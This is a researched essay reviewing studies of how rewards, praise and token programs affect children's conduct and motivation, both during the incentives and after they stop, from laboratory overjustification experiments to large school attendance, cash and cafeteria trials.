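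Researchers reported no reliability figures for 33 of the scales. Reliability is the consistency of a measure, such as whether a pupil's answers to its questions agree with one another. Validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to, received even less attention, and studies of only five of the 36 programs addressed it. This is the more serious gap for measures of character, because a pupil who always claims never to lie will give very consistent answers whether or not the claim is true.

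The Inquiry had used such claims to test for lying, asking pupils about approved and disapproved conduct to detect false answers given to win approval. On a modern questionnaire, the same answers could count as evidence of good character. A program can make this worse by teaching pupils which answers adults want to hear. Self-reports are still useful because only pupils have direct access to their own motives, and an anonymous questionnaire may uncover misconduct that no teacher saw.

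Teachers' ratings are valuable because teachers can compare a pupil with many others and watch the pupil for months. But teachers see little of what pupils do when no teacher is present, and they often know which pupils are in the program. In a two-year study in Weber County, Utah, teachers in program classrooms reported a large fall in problem behavior, while it rose in the comparison schools. The pupils may have improved, but the teachers reporting the improvement were teaching the program themselves. The federal trials discussed later also relied heavily on reports from pupils, parents and teachers.

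Discipline records avoid some of this bias, and schools already collect them, but they include only the misconduct that an adult noticed and chose to write down. If a character program leads teachers to talk to pupils instead of sending them to the office, referrals will fall even if pupils' behavior doesn't change.

Tests of moral reasoning are even further from conduct. In the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's approach, pupils discuss moral dilemmas and researchers score the maturity of their reasoning in stages. ASCD reports that about 80 percent of semester-length studies found an average gain of a quarter to half a stage, but none of the studies it reviewed measured behavior. Tests of moral knowledge also require someone to decide which answers are right. When Hartshorne and May asked 60 graduate students to help set the answers for their test of duties, 64 percent said that praying at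 least once a day was a duty. The researchers overruled them and gave full marks for saying that it was not.

Some researchers have gone back to watching what children do. *Chopping the Cherry Tree*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Kang Lee and colleagues in which children aged 3 to 7 were tempted to cheat in a game, heard a story, and then had to say whether they had cheated. Some heard the tale of George Washington, whose father praises him for confessing, while a comparison group heard a fable unrelated to honesty. The researchers reported in 2014 that the Washington story made children more likely to confess, while stories in which liars suffer for lying did not. Unlike the Inquiry, this experiment could show that the story caused the difference. But the children were tested soon after hearing that honesty earns praise, so they may have confessed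 to win praise themselves.

Other tasks give children complete privacy. Alessandro Bucciol and Marco Piovesan (2011) had children toss a coin alone and report the result, with a prize for only one outcome. The children reported the winning outcome more than half the time, but not always. If 70 of 100 children say they won, about 50 probably did, so roughly 20 of the 50 losers lied. Researchers cannot tell which children lied, so they cannot add up one child's honest and dishonest acts across many such tasks. They could still use the coin toss to compare schools that taught honesty with schools that did not.

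## Laboratory experiments on rewarding and praising children's good conduct

The Character Education Inquiry recorded what children did when they thought nobody could find out, but it never rewarded good conduct and then withdrew the reward. In the early 1970s, psychologists began to run experiments in which they rewarded children and then stopped. They first studied drawing, which is easier to measure than kindness.

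Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, put felt-tip markers and paper in a nursery school at Stanford University and recorded which children chose to use them. They kept only the most interested children, about half according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review of research in psychology and economics. This left 51 children aged 3 to 5. Each child then drew for a visitor in another room for about six minutes. One group agreed to draw after being told they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Another group received the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and the rest neither expected nor received one.

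A week or two later, the markers were back in the classroom and nobody offered certificates. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now spent 8.6 percent of their free play drawing, compared with 16.7 percent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 percent for those who had received a surprise certificate. Since the surprise group received the same certificate and drew as much as anyone, it seems that the promise, not the certificate itself, reduced the first group's drawing, presumably because it gave children a reason to draw other than liking it. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) note in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* that later experimenters repeated the finding with preschoolers and elementary pupils, using other tasks and rewards.

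### Which rewards lower later interest

By the 1990s psychologists had run more than a hundred such experiments. Most measured how much people kept doing the task after the rewards stopped and they were free to do something else, how interesting they said the task was, or both. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, pooled 128 studies and sorted the rewards by what people had to do to get them. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku, did the same with 142 randomized laboratory experiments.

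The table gives their estimates, in standard deviations, for free-choice behavior after the rewards stopped. A minus sign means people who had received rewards did less than people who had not.

| Reward | Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Given as a surprise | No clear effect | No clear effect |
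| Praise or other positive feedback | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 means that about 66 percent of the unrewarded people afterward did more of the task than the average rewarded person. Reported interest in the task changed less than behavior. Rewards for taking part lowered reported interest by about 0.15 in both analyses.

Judy Cameron and David Pierce of the University of Alberta analyzed much of the same research, but their 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 studies found no general loss of interest. When critics objected, Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that harm occurred only in "a highly restricted set of conditions" that were easy to avoid.

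Part of the disagreement was over how to treat dull tasks. Cameron and Pierce had averaged these with enjoyable ones, which could hide a loss of interest in the enjoyable ones. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, separated the two. They found that rewards for dull tasks increased how much people did them afterward. On enjoyable tasks, praise helped, but tangible rewards did harm if people expected them and could get them without doing especially well. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, objected that Cameron's group was on its fourth meta-analysis and fourth theory, and that the new analysis appeared to repeat the errors of the other three.

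Cameron's group and Deci, Koestner and Ryan both found that praise usually does no harm and often helps, and that promising people a prize for merely doing something enjoyable makes them do less of it later. They disagree about prizes for doing well. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that these reduced later behavior, while Cameron's group found no loss and sometimes a gain. Lehtivuori's newer thesis partly supports both sides, since it found that such prizes lowered later behavior by 0.24 but raised reported interest by 0.11. However, the thesis followed Deci's procedure and started from his theory, so it is not an entirely independent check.

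Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, also describe the harmful conditions as "easily avoidable". That may be true in a laboratory, but a reward card promises a pupil a prize in advance just for doing what the teacher asks, which is close to the arrangement that both camps found harmful. A better defense for schools is that teachers mostly give such cards to pupils who are not yet behaving as asked, and so have little interest in doing so to lose. This defense is weaker for a whole-class program, because it promises the same snack to the child who shouts out and to the child who was already waiting politely.

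Even this conclusion rests on studies of activities other than good conduct. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, virtually all the studies used simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing. A child who loses interest in drawing has not changed in character. Far fewer experiments have rewarded children for being kind.

### Toys for helping

The best-known of these experiments was reported in Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). A woman sat at a desk, dropped something such as a pen, and strained to reach it. Toddlers could pick it up and hand it to her. The researchers randomly assigned the children to one of three responses. When a child helped, the woman either offered a cube that the child could drop into a machine to make a jingling noise, thanked and praised the child by name, or took the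 object and carried on.

Once a child had helped five times, the woman stopped giving cubes or praise. She then dropped things on nine more occasions. A toy instrument with lights and melodies was now across the room, so helping usually meant leaving a game. Children who had received nothing helped on 89 percent of these occasions, compared with 81 percent for those who had received praise and 53 percent for those who had received cubes.

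All three groups were about equally quick to help at the start, needing roughly six opportunities to help five times. Extinction alone should have lowered the cube group's rate of helping only to that of the unrewarded group. Its rate was much lower, which fits the overjustification effect better.

Disappointment could produce the same result. A toddler who has just learned that handing over a pen earns a cube may keep the pen, or wait to see whether a cube appears. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children had come to see helping as a means to something better. Their experiment cannot distinguish that lasting change from a few minutes of annoyance, because the same woman gave the cubes and then stopped giving them, and the test came in the same session.

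Each group also had only 12 children. The published averages and test statistic imply a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between the cube group and the unrewarded group, roughly three times the typical effect in the drawing and puzzle experiments. Small studies can detect only very large differences, so the differences they find tend to be exaggerated. Two of the 12 rewarded children stopped helping completely, which lowered their group's average considerably. The other ten averaged about 64 percent, which is still low.

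The study provides even less evidence about praise. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall in helping of about 30 percentage points to a rise of about 15, so they do not show that praise is harmless. Praise also had little room to increase helping, because nearly every child in the unrewarded group already helped nearly every time.

Zapata (2024) tried the experiment with four-year-olds for a student thesis at the University of Antioquia in Colombia, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, and found that no rewarded child stopped cooperating. This is mildly reassuring, but counting only the children who stopped altogether would also have missed most of the drop in the original experiment.

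Rewards do increase helping among somewhat older children while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, a review of why young children help, describes a study by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when told they would be rewarded. The review contrasts this with the toddler experiment, and suggests that the toddlers' helping fell because they received the reward only after helping. But the toddlers also knew about the reward in advance, because the woman at the desk offered the cube while she was still reaching for the pen. A simpler explanation is that Guttmann and colleagues measured helping while the reward was on offer, whereas Warneken and Tomasello measured it after the rewards had stopped.

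Before the toddler study, the only evidence that rewards undermine helping came from a 1989 study of children aged 6 to 12 by Fabes and colleagues. Dewar (2020), who writes about child-rearing research at Parenting Science, describes how the children sorted paper to benefit children in the hospital. An adult had promised some of them a small toy for helping. When the children later had a chance to sort more paper without a reward, those who had earned a toy spent less time sorting and got less done than the others.

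Sorting paper is dull, so the children who worked without a reward were probably doing it for the patients, and the toy may have replaced that reason. But the adult did not mention the patients again before the second round, so a child could reasonably have concluded that the charitable part was over, especially one who had just worked for a toy. The result therefore does not distinguish a loss of kindness from a judgment about what the second round was for.

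### Gifts for sharing

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello tested whether gifts also undermine sharing, which, unlike helping to pick up a pen, leaves the child with less. They ran two studies with 48 three-year-olds each. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, three to the child and one to the puppet. They used the marbles to feed "hungry" boxes, competing to feed theirs best. In the first study, the puppet promised some children a gift, such as a balloon or an animal-shaped eraser, if they gave up a marble. It praised others for sharing and made no special response to the rest.

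After three rounds the puppet stopped giving gifts and praise. Children who had received gifts then gave up marbles less often than children in either of the other groups. They also shared less in two situations in which nobody had rewarded them before. When an adult handed the child three dice and the puppet one, no child in the gift group gave a die away. When each child received six stickers to keep or divide, five of the 16 children in the gift group kept them all, compared with one child in the praise group and none in the third group.

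Teachers usually hope that good conduct will carry over to new settings, but in this experiment the children's reluctance carried over. However, the puppet had told the gift group that it would not give any more presents, even though a box of them was in plain sight. The children may have retaliated because they thought the puppet was being mean.

Ulber and her colleagues ran the second study to test this possibility. An adult gave out the gifts and left the room during the marble and dice rounds that followed, so the children had no reason to resent the puppet. The children in the gift group still shared fewer dice. The difference in marbles was smaller, and one that large would occur by chance about one time in 13 if gifts had no effect. The three groups gave away about the same number of stickers, although the children who had received gifts needed more prompting. The researchers suggest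 that the adult's presence during the sticker round may have led the children to hope for another gift.

Ulber and colleagues found a clear effect on marbles and dice when they combined both studies. But the combined data include the first study, which used an ungenerous puppet, so the second study alone is a fairer test. Its results suggest that rewards do some harm, but the harm was smaller and less consistent than the first study implied. The dice result is also hard to generalize from, because three-year-olds shared dice in only about a quarter of the rounds anyway.

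### Praise for the act and praise for the child

In both of these experiments, the adults or the puppet praised what the child had done. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler compared this with praise for the child's character in *Attribution, Reinforcement, and Altruism* (1980). Children won prizes in a game and donated some of them to poor children. An adult then told some of the donors that giving had been a nice and helpful thing to do, and others that they were the kind of person who likes to help. Ulber and colleagues report that both kinds of praise increased later donations. But among eight-year-olds, praise for character carried over better to other forms of generosity, some of them weeks later. Five-year-olds showed little lasting benefit from it, and by age ten both kinds of praise worked about equally well.

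That age pattern fits the idea that children need some notion of a lasting self before they can apply a compliment to it. It also means that the advantage of praising character appears only in a rather narrow range of ages. *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism* (Mills and Grusec, 1989) found this advantage again in eight- and nine-year-olds, whose sharing and view of themselves improved after praise for their character but not after other praise.

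Material rewards may instead weaken children's image of themselves as helpful. Kohn (2015), a prominent critic of rewards, cites a study in which second and third graders received rewards for donating or fines for not helping. They were less likely than other children to say they had acted because they wanted to help. These explanations are useful because most of the other experiments infer children's reasoning from their later behavior.

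Adults can also describe children as good before they have done anything to earn it. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, researchers repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy people, and told another that they should be. The first message reduced littering more. The researchers thought that "should" implies that a child is falling short, while the compliment hides the adult's attempt to change them. Teachers may be uncomfortable with a method whose advantage is that pupils don't notice it, and it may stop working once they do.

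Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton tested an even smaller change of wording in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"* (2014). In two experiments with 149 children aged 3 to 6, an adult talked either about helping or about being a helper. The children then had several chances to interrupt their play and help, for example by picking up spilled crayons. Those who had heard about being a helper helped more, while talk about helping had no more effect than not mentioning it. The adult's words were an invitation rather than praise, since the children had not yet helped.

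Later work complicates the result. In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues studied 139 four- and five-year-olds who ran into trouble while helping. Children whom an adult had asked to be helpers felt worse about failed attempts and helped less afterward than children asked to help. A child asked to be a helper may take an accident, such as spilling milk, as a sign that she isn't one. The effects of such small changes in wording may also be unreliable. Bryan and others had reported that asking American adults about being a voter instead of about voting raised turnout, but Alan Gerber and colleagues found no such effect in a larger field experiment in 2016. Bryan's group argued that the elections were too different for a fair test.

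Praise can also give children a reputation that they then lie to protect. In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck praised fifth graders for doing well on a set of problems, telling some that they must be smart and others that they must have worked hard. The children then all did badly on a harder set and reported their scores to a child they didn't know at another school. Nearly 40 percent of those praised for intelligence exaggerated their scores, about three times the rate among those praised for effort.

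In *Praising Young Children for Being Smart Promotes Cheating* (2017), Li Zhao and colleagues had 300 children in eastern China, aged 3 and 5, play a guessing game with cards. An adult told some that they were smart, told others that they had done well this time, and gave the rest no praise. She then asked them not to peek and left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. The children she had called smart peeked more than either other group. Some of the same researchers later found that telling children they had a reputation for being smart had a similar effect.

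Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) repeated the comparison of praise for intelligence with praise for effort among Chinese schoolchildren and found little sign that the type of praise changed how the children performed after failing. They studied performance, not honesty, so their result does not contradict the cheating result, but research on both outcomes draws on the same theory about why praise for intelligence is harmful.

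Telling children "you're smart" led to more cheating, while telling them "you're a helper" led to more helping, although both phrases praise the child instead of the act. The difference may lie in what a child can do to keep the label. A child has to help somebody to remain a helper, at least while people are watching, but can remain "smart" by peeking at the right answer. If so, praise for character teaches children to protect their self-image, and whether they act well depends on what that image is and who can check it. None of the experiments on helpers gave children a chance to help in secret, so they cannot show whether the label increases helping when no one else will know.

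### Five cubes and three gifts

These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the Inquiry's surveys of clubs and Sunday schools. The researchers chose at random which children got a reward, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the reward or from losing it.

But the rewards were brief. The toddlers received five cubes and the three-year-olds three gifts, and the researchers measured the results in the same session. Even the Stanford children earned only one certificate. A school may reward a pupil every day for years. That could weaken the pupil's interest in behaving well more than a few rewards would, or it could give the pupil time to find other reasons to behave well, such as friendlier classmates, that remain after the prizes stop. A 25-minute session with a puppet can't show which of these would happen.

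Evidence on the effects of rewarding children for years comes mostly from families, where rewards were not randomly assigned. Dewar reports that in the paper-sorting experiment of Fabes and colleagues, the toy did the most harm to children whose parents routinely used tangible rewards at home. Years of rewards may have made these children quicker to see a good deed as a transaction, but parents may also resort to prizes when their children are unwilling to help without them. In *The Effects of Perceptions of Parents Use of Social and Material Rewards*, Carlo, Samper and colleagues (2016) surveyed 640 adolescents in Spain and 552 in the United States. Those who said their parents used social rewards, such as praise, generally reported more helpful behavior. The direction of cause is unclear here too, because considerate teenagers give their parents more to praise.

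The experiments also began with children who already wanted to do the rewarded activity. Lepper and his colleagues chose children who liked to draw, and Ulber and her colleagues dropped nine who refused to share during training. That was the right way to test whether a reward damages a motive, but the experiments cannot show whether a reward creates one. Some such motive probably exists very early. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, found that toddlers looked happier giving than receiving, and happier giving to others than to themselves. Ulber and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether their three-year-olds were born with a wish to be fair or had learned it at home.

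Most of these studies would have excluded a child who kept her blocks to herself. Warneken and Tomasello started with 54 toddlers and tested only 36 of them to the end. Of the other 18, eight would not leave their parents, five helped too seldom to continue, and five walked happily around the room but never picked anything up. Warneken and Tomasello thought that rewards might benefit children with little inclination to help, but these last five never received one, because the experimenter gave the reward, a cube, only after a child had helped.

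## Token programs and paid incentives after the rewards stop

Token programs, unlike the laboratory experiments, are usually for pupils who don't yet behave as adults want, and they run for weeks or months. Adults give points or small objects for good behavior, and pupils exchange them for goods or privileges. ABA International's *Token Reinforcement* describes an early program by Ayllon and Azrin, who gave tokens to long-term psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. It also cites a textbook definition with three parts: a list of target behaviors, the tokens, and a menu of things the tokens can buy.

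Suppose Leo, a third-grader, shouts out about 12 times a day. His teacher first chooses a target behavior that two observers would count the same way, such as "raises a hand and waits" rather than "is considerate." She gives Leo a plastic chip each time he waits and tells him what it is for. Ten chips buy ten minutes of free time, and thirty buy the right to choose a class game. She may have to adjust this exchange rate. If Leo earns enough chips for free time by mid-morning, he has little reason to wait his turn after that, and if it takes him two weeks, he may give up.

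The teacher also sets a schedule for how often the behavior earns a chip, perhaps every time at first and later about every third time. Finally, she fades the program, or removes it gradually. She requires more chips for each reward, opens the "shop" weekly instead of daily, replaces chips with praise and then puts the chips away. Some schools run one point system for everybody, as in a 2022 federal trial, and others reward whole teams, as in the Good Behavior Game.

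### Why proof that tokens work is bad news for maintenance

In a reversal design, researchers withdraw a reward and then bring it back. These invented figures show this design for Leo's shout-outs over four weeks.

| Week | Condition | Shout-outs, Monday to Friday | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chips | 12, 11, 13, 12, 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Chips | 6, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | No chips | 7, 10, 11, 11, 11 | 10 |
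| 4 | Chips | 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 |

After two weeks, the chips' apparent effect could be due to a talkative friend moving to another desk on the Monday the chips started. The next two weeks make that explanation unlikely, because the friend would have had to come back just as the chips stopped and leave again just as the chips returned.

Leo's average fell by 9 shout-outs a day with the chips, then rose by 7 in the third week, when they were taken away. He lost 78 percent of the improvement, which is discouraging for a school that wants lasting change. If he had stayed at 3, his teacher would have been delighted, but the researcher could not have told whether the chips or the friend's move had helped him. Researchers can address this problem by starting the chips on different dates for different pupils and checking whether each pupil improves when their own chips begin. They can also give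 chips to a randomly chosen group and compare it with the rest, both during the program and afterward.

This conflict probably affects which studies exist. Researchers who want to prove that a reward works have a reason to choose behavior that will return to its earlier level when the reward stops. If the behavior doesn't return to that level, the study can look as if it failed to show an effect. Reversal studies also tend to stop the reward abruptly, whereas a careful teacher would phase it out. For both reasons, these studies may make token programs look less durable than they can be.

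Much of the research on classroom tokens consists of small studies of this kind. Soares and colleagues pooled 28 of them in 2016 and estimated an average effect of 0.82, on a scale from −1 to 1. The statistic compares observations made before the tokens were introduced with observations made while they were in use, and subtracts the share of comparisons that show a worsening from the share that show an improvement. Leo's first two weeks would score 1, because his worst day with chips was better than his best day without them. An effect of 0.82 is large on this scale, but it isn't measured in standard deviations, and it covers only the period when pupils were earning tokens.

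Token programs have a much weaker record after the tokens stop. Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed these programs in 1972 and concluded that behavior generally returned to or near its old level. Ten years later, Kazdin reported considerable progress in making gains last.

Residents of Achievement Place, a group home for juvenile offenders that used tokens, improved more during their stay than young people in other group homes, according to Athabasca University's teaching text *Token Economies*. The advantage disappeared in the year after release. Both groups still offended less than they had before treatment, but at rates well above national norms. Without the comparison group, an observer would have seen a lasting improvement among the Achievement Place residents and might have credited it to the tokens.

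### Planning for the end of the rewards

In their 1977 review of how trained behavior spreads, Stokes and Baer called the most common approach "train and hope". Practitioners changed a behavior and noted whether it also appeared at other times and places, but did nothing to make that happen. About half of the work Stokes and Baer reviewed took this approach.

Stokes and Baer listed several ways to help a behavior last and spread, besides teaching behavior that other people will naturally reward. Leo's teacher could ask other teachers to give him chips in music and gym, so that he practices waiting with several adults. She could have him practice with the children he sits with at lunch, whose presence may later remind him to wait. She could also hand out chips unpredictably, so that he can't tell when waiting will earn one.

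Unpredictable rewards may keep Leo waiting his turn long after the chips stop, partly because he hasn't noticed that they have stopped. They prolong the reward's influence without giving him another reason to wait. A teacher with 25 pupils may be grateful that the behavior lasts, but this is poor evidence that Leo has come to care about letting others speak.

Teaching pupils to judge their own behavior comes closer to what character educators want. Epstein (1978), in *Self Control Procedure for the Maintenance of Nondisruptive Behavior*, describes a study by Drabman, Spitalnik and O'Leary, who taught disruptive children to evaluate themselves through a matching procedure. The children remained less disruptive when nobody else was evaluating them and also behaved better outside the experimental setting. Another team later replicated the results.

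A pupil who rates her own conduct has to compare it with a standard, which is a step toward adopting one. But if her ratings earn her points, she is still being rewarded even though no adult is judging her. She may behave well for the points, or she may award herself more of them. To show that she has adopted the standard, researchers would have to stop the points too and keep observing her. Epstein thought practitioners had not done their job for their clients unless they had produced lasting change or looked for it.

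### Certificates and pencils for attendance

Studies of a few disruptive pupils cannot show how ordinary pupils react when a reward ends, so researchers have randomly assigned rewards to much larger groups, often for attendance. Attending school is hardly a virtue, but schools record it every day with or without a reward, so researchers can track it after the reward ends.

In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021) studied 15,329 California pupils in grades 6 to 12 who had attended every day in at least one month that fall. In late January the researchers mailed one randomly chosen group a surprise certificate for that month. They offered another group a certificate for perfect attendance in February, and the rest received nothing. The letters to both groups said that the award would not be available again that year.

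Pupils who received the surprise certificate missed 8.3 percent more school in February than pupils who received no letter, a difference of 0.06 days each, or about one extra absence for every 17 pupils. The offer of a certificate made no difference in February. In March, after the offer had expired, pupils who had received it missed 8.9 percent more school than the comparison group. Robinson and colleagues had not planned the March analysis, so the February result is firmer. Both effects were small, at about 0.05 standard deviations.

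Extinction does not explain the March result well, because attendance had not risen in the first place. The February result also differs from that of the Stanford drawing experiment, in which surprise certificates did no harm. Robinson and colleagues think that pupils drew a conclusion from the award. A pupil who had never thought much about attending every day learned that the county considered it exceptional, and may have decided that she could take a day off. Their follow-up survey experiment supported this explanation, suggesting that awards make perfect attendance seem less common and less expected.

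The surprise certificate did the most harm to pupils with low grades or test scores. Only 53 percent of them attended every day in February, compared with 60 percent of similar pupils who received nothing. This finding is less certain because Robinson and colleagues had grades or scores for only 42 percent of the sample. In a separate survey, only 2 percent of teachers predicted that such an award would reduce attendance. Awards for moral conduct could also backfire, although this trial did not test that. For example, if a school holds an assembly to honor a pupil for returning a lost wallet, other pupils may conclude that most people would have kept it.

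Younger pupils may respond better to the offer of a reward. Sixth-graders who could earn a certificate in February missed 0.12 fewer days of school that month than those in the comparison group, but there was no such benefit in higher grades.

Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Rewards for Student Attendance*, found that attendance rose clearly while a reward was on offer. They studied 799 third-graders in 68 classes run by a nongovernmental organization in the slums of Ahmedabad, India. In randomly chosen classes, supervisors promised two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser to every pupil who attended more than 85 percent of the time over 39 days. The supervisors also explained why attendance mattered and put an attendance chart on the wall. Investigators made unannounced visits to check attendance.

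The prize scheme raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points while it lasted. One month after it ended, attendance was 1.4 points higher than in the comparison classes, and after two months it was 3.4 points lower, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. From these averages alone, a school would have concluded that the prizes worked temporarily and did no harm afterward.

The pupils who had been absent on the investigators' first visit, months before the scheme, fared worse. Two months after it ended, they were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be in class than similar pupils who had never heard of the prize. They also scored 0.59 standard deviations lower on an end-of-year test and were less confident that they could learn something new. A single absence is a crude way to identify unmotivated pupils, but it seems unlikely to have produced these differences by itself, since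 the comparison pupils had missed the same visit.

Discouragement fits the results better than the idea that prizes replaced pupils' interest in school. If prizes had replaced that interest, attendance should have fallen most among the pupils who were most interested to begin with, but pupils who had been present on the first visit came just as often afterward as their counterparts in other classes. Among pupils with poor attendance, those who missed the target were 16.8 percentage points less likely to attend later, while those who reached it showed no significant drop. Visaria and colleagues did not choose at random which pupils reached the target, so the successful pupils may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer problems at home. Still, a reward that only good attenders can easily win risks discouraging the others.

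### Money for schoolwork and behavior

The economist Roland Fryer has tested cash on a much larger scale. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports on trials with about 27,000 pupils at 203 schools, roughly half of which offered payments. Second-graders in Dallas earned $2 for each book they read and passed a quiz on. Pupils in New York earned money for test results, and ninth-graders in Chicago for grades. The trials distributed $9.4 million in all, and average scores on state tests did not detectably change in any of the three cities.

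Paid and unpaid pupils differed by an average of only 0.017 standard deviations on a questionnaire about intrinsic motivation. This is some reassurance for schools that worry about the effect of cash rewards on motivation. But Fryer concedes that it may be a weak test, because the payments had so little effect on what pupils did. Most pupils did not act on the incentive, so they had little reason to reinterpret why they were studying.

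Education Week (2010) reported that the Dallas pupils' gains in reading continued after the experiment. In Fryer's published results, the average gain in reading for Dallas was only 0.01 standard deviations, averaged across pupils who took the tests in English, who gained 0.17, and those who took them in Spanish, who lost 0.12. The loss could easily be due to chance. If the first group did keep its gain, practice is enough to explain it, because a child who has read more books will probably read better the following year whether or not she enjoys reading.

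*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) describes a program in Washington, DC, that paid pupils in grades 6 to 8 up to $100 every two weeks for attendance, good behavior, test results and two other goals that each school chose. Paid pupils committed 28 percent fewer behavioral offenses than pupils in the comparison schools, a large improvement for a school program. But they were still earning money at the time, so the figure cannot show whether they would have behaved as well without it.

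In a related trial in Houston, fifth-graders and their parents each earned $2 for every math objective the child mastered, and teachers could earn bonuses. Two years after the payments ended, pupils who had started out strong in math were 0.33 standard deviations ahead of similar pupils in the comparison schools. Those who had started out weak were no better at math and 0.13 standard deviations behind in reading, though the reading difference was only borderline statistically significant. Fryer and colleagues suspect that pupils had shifted effort from other subjects to math.

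Skill can account for both results without any change in what the pupils cared about, since math builds on earlier math and a year of neglected reading is hard to make up. The loss in reading is also a warning for character programs. Teachers can count raised hands much more easily than acts of tact, and pupils who earn points for raising their hands may put less effort into being tactful.

Fryer's (2022) advice to schools includes "Don't think effects go away after incentives are removed" and a warning not to believe that incentives destroy intrinsic motivation. The results for strong pupils in Houston support the first point, but the results for weak pupils, for whom schools usually want incentives, do not. The second point is a reasonable reply to people who think that any payment ruins a child's interest, but it goes too far if it means that schools can stop checking for this harm.

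In England, Simon Burgess and colleagues offered pupils aged 15 and 16 at 63 schools either cash or outings for attendance, conduct, classwork and homework. On average, neither offer significantly improved results in the national exams. But exam results are a poor guide to whether effort lasted, because pupils may have worked harder without learning much more, or stopped working when the rewards ended.

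### Fruit at lunch

The most encouraging results after rewards ended come from school cafeterias. Loewenstein, Price and Volpp (2016), in *Habit formation in children*, studied about 8,000 children at 40 elementary schools in Utah. A child who ate a serving of fruit or vegetables with a school lunch received a special coin worth 25 cents at the school store, carnival or book fair. Schools offered the coins for three or five weeks, assigned at random. Observers stood by the trash cans to see what each child had eaten, and continued for two months after the coins stopped. The table shows the percentage of children who ate at least one serving.

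| Period | Three weeks of coins | Five weeks of coins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coins | 39.9 | 37.6 |
| While earning coins | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| One month after | 49.6 | 58.5 |
| Two months after | 48.1 | 54.0 |

Two months after schools stopped giving children coins for eating fruit, those that had run the program for three weeks had kept 22 percent of their improvement, and those that had run it for five weeks had kept 39 percent. If the coins had destroyed children's interest in fruit, the children should have ended up eating less of it than they did before the program.

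Every school in the study gave out coins, so something other than the coins could have raised the later figures. Loewenstein and colleagues started the program on different dates at different schools, which makes a single outside cause unlikely. They also point to an earlier study by Just and Price, in which fruit and vegetable eating declined slightly at schools that offered no reward.

A bigger worry is that the people who had handed out the coins were still standing by the trash cans, so the children may have kept eating fruit to please them. Just and Price also kept observers in the cafeteria, after only five days of rewards, and the children returned to their old eating habits within a month. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that observers alone do not keep children eating fruit. That is fair, but five weeks of encouragement from the same adults may make children want to please them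 more than five days would.

Some schools were concerned that children were earning coins by hiding vegetables in their milk cartons instead of eating them, and had to make announcements about honesty. Any such cheating would have inflated the figures for the reward period but not the later ones, because an empty tray no longer earned anything.

Other experiments with food have had mixed results. In *The Behavioralist as Nutritionist*, a study of more than 1,500 children, 17 percent chose a healthy snack without a reward, compared with about 75 percent when they could earn a small reward. There was some evidence that the effect continued after the rewards stopped. For four weeks, Belot and colleagues gave children stickers and small gifts for choosing healthy lunches, but they found little sign of a difference six months later.

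### Habit and value

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest three reasons why some children went on eating fruit. They may have formed a habit, discovered that they liked fruit, or stopped being teased for eating it because it had become normal at lunch. If habit was the reason, five weeks of coins should have worked better than three, because habits grow stronger with repetition. The five-week schools did keep more of their improvement, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive.

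Moving the fruit to the far end of the cafeteria would help show why children still choose it after the rewards stop. A child with only a habit might walk past its old spot without missing it. A child who had acquired a taste for fruit would go and find it, and a child who was following the others would take it if they did. None of these children needs to value healthy eating. A child who did would sometimes choose the fruit even when she wanted a cookie and her friends were all eating one.

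After Charness and Gneezy stopped paying college students to go to the gym, those who had been paid for repeated visits still went about 0.6 more times a week than the others. Routine seems the best explanation. When Acland and Levy repeated the experiment, they found a smaller difference of 0.26 visits, and it shrank over the winter vacation, when students' routines were interrupted.

Payments can also help people do something they already value. Volpp and colleagues offered smokers up to $750 to quit. Six months after the incentives ended, 9.4 percent of them were not smoking, compared with 3.6 percent of smokers who were not offered money. Many of those who quit had probably wanted to for years, so the money may have helped them through the hardest months without giving them a new reason to quit.

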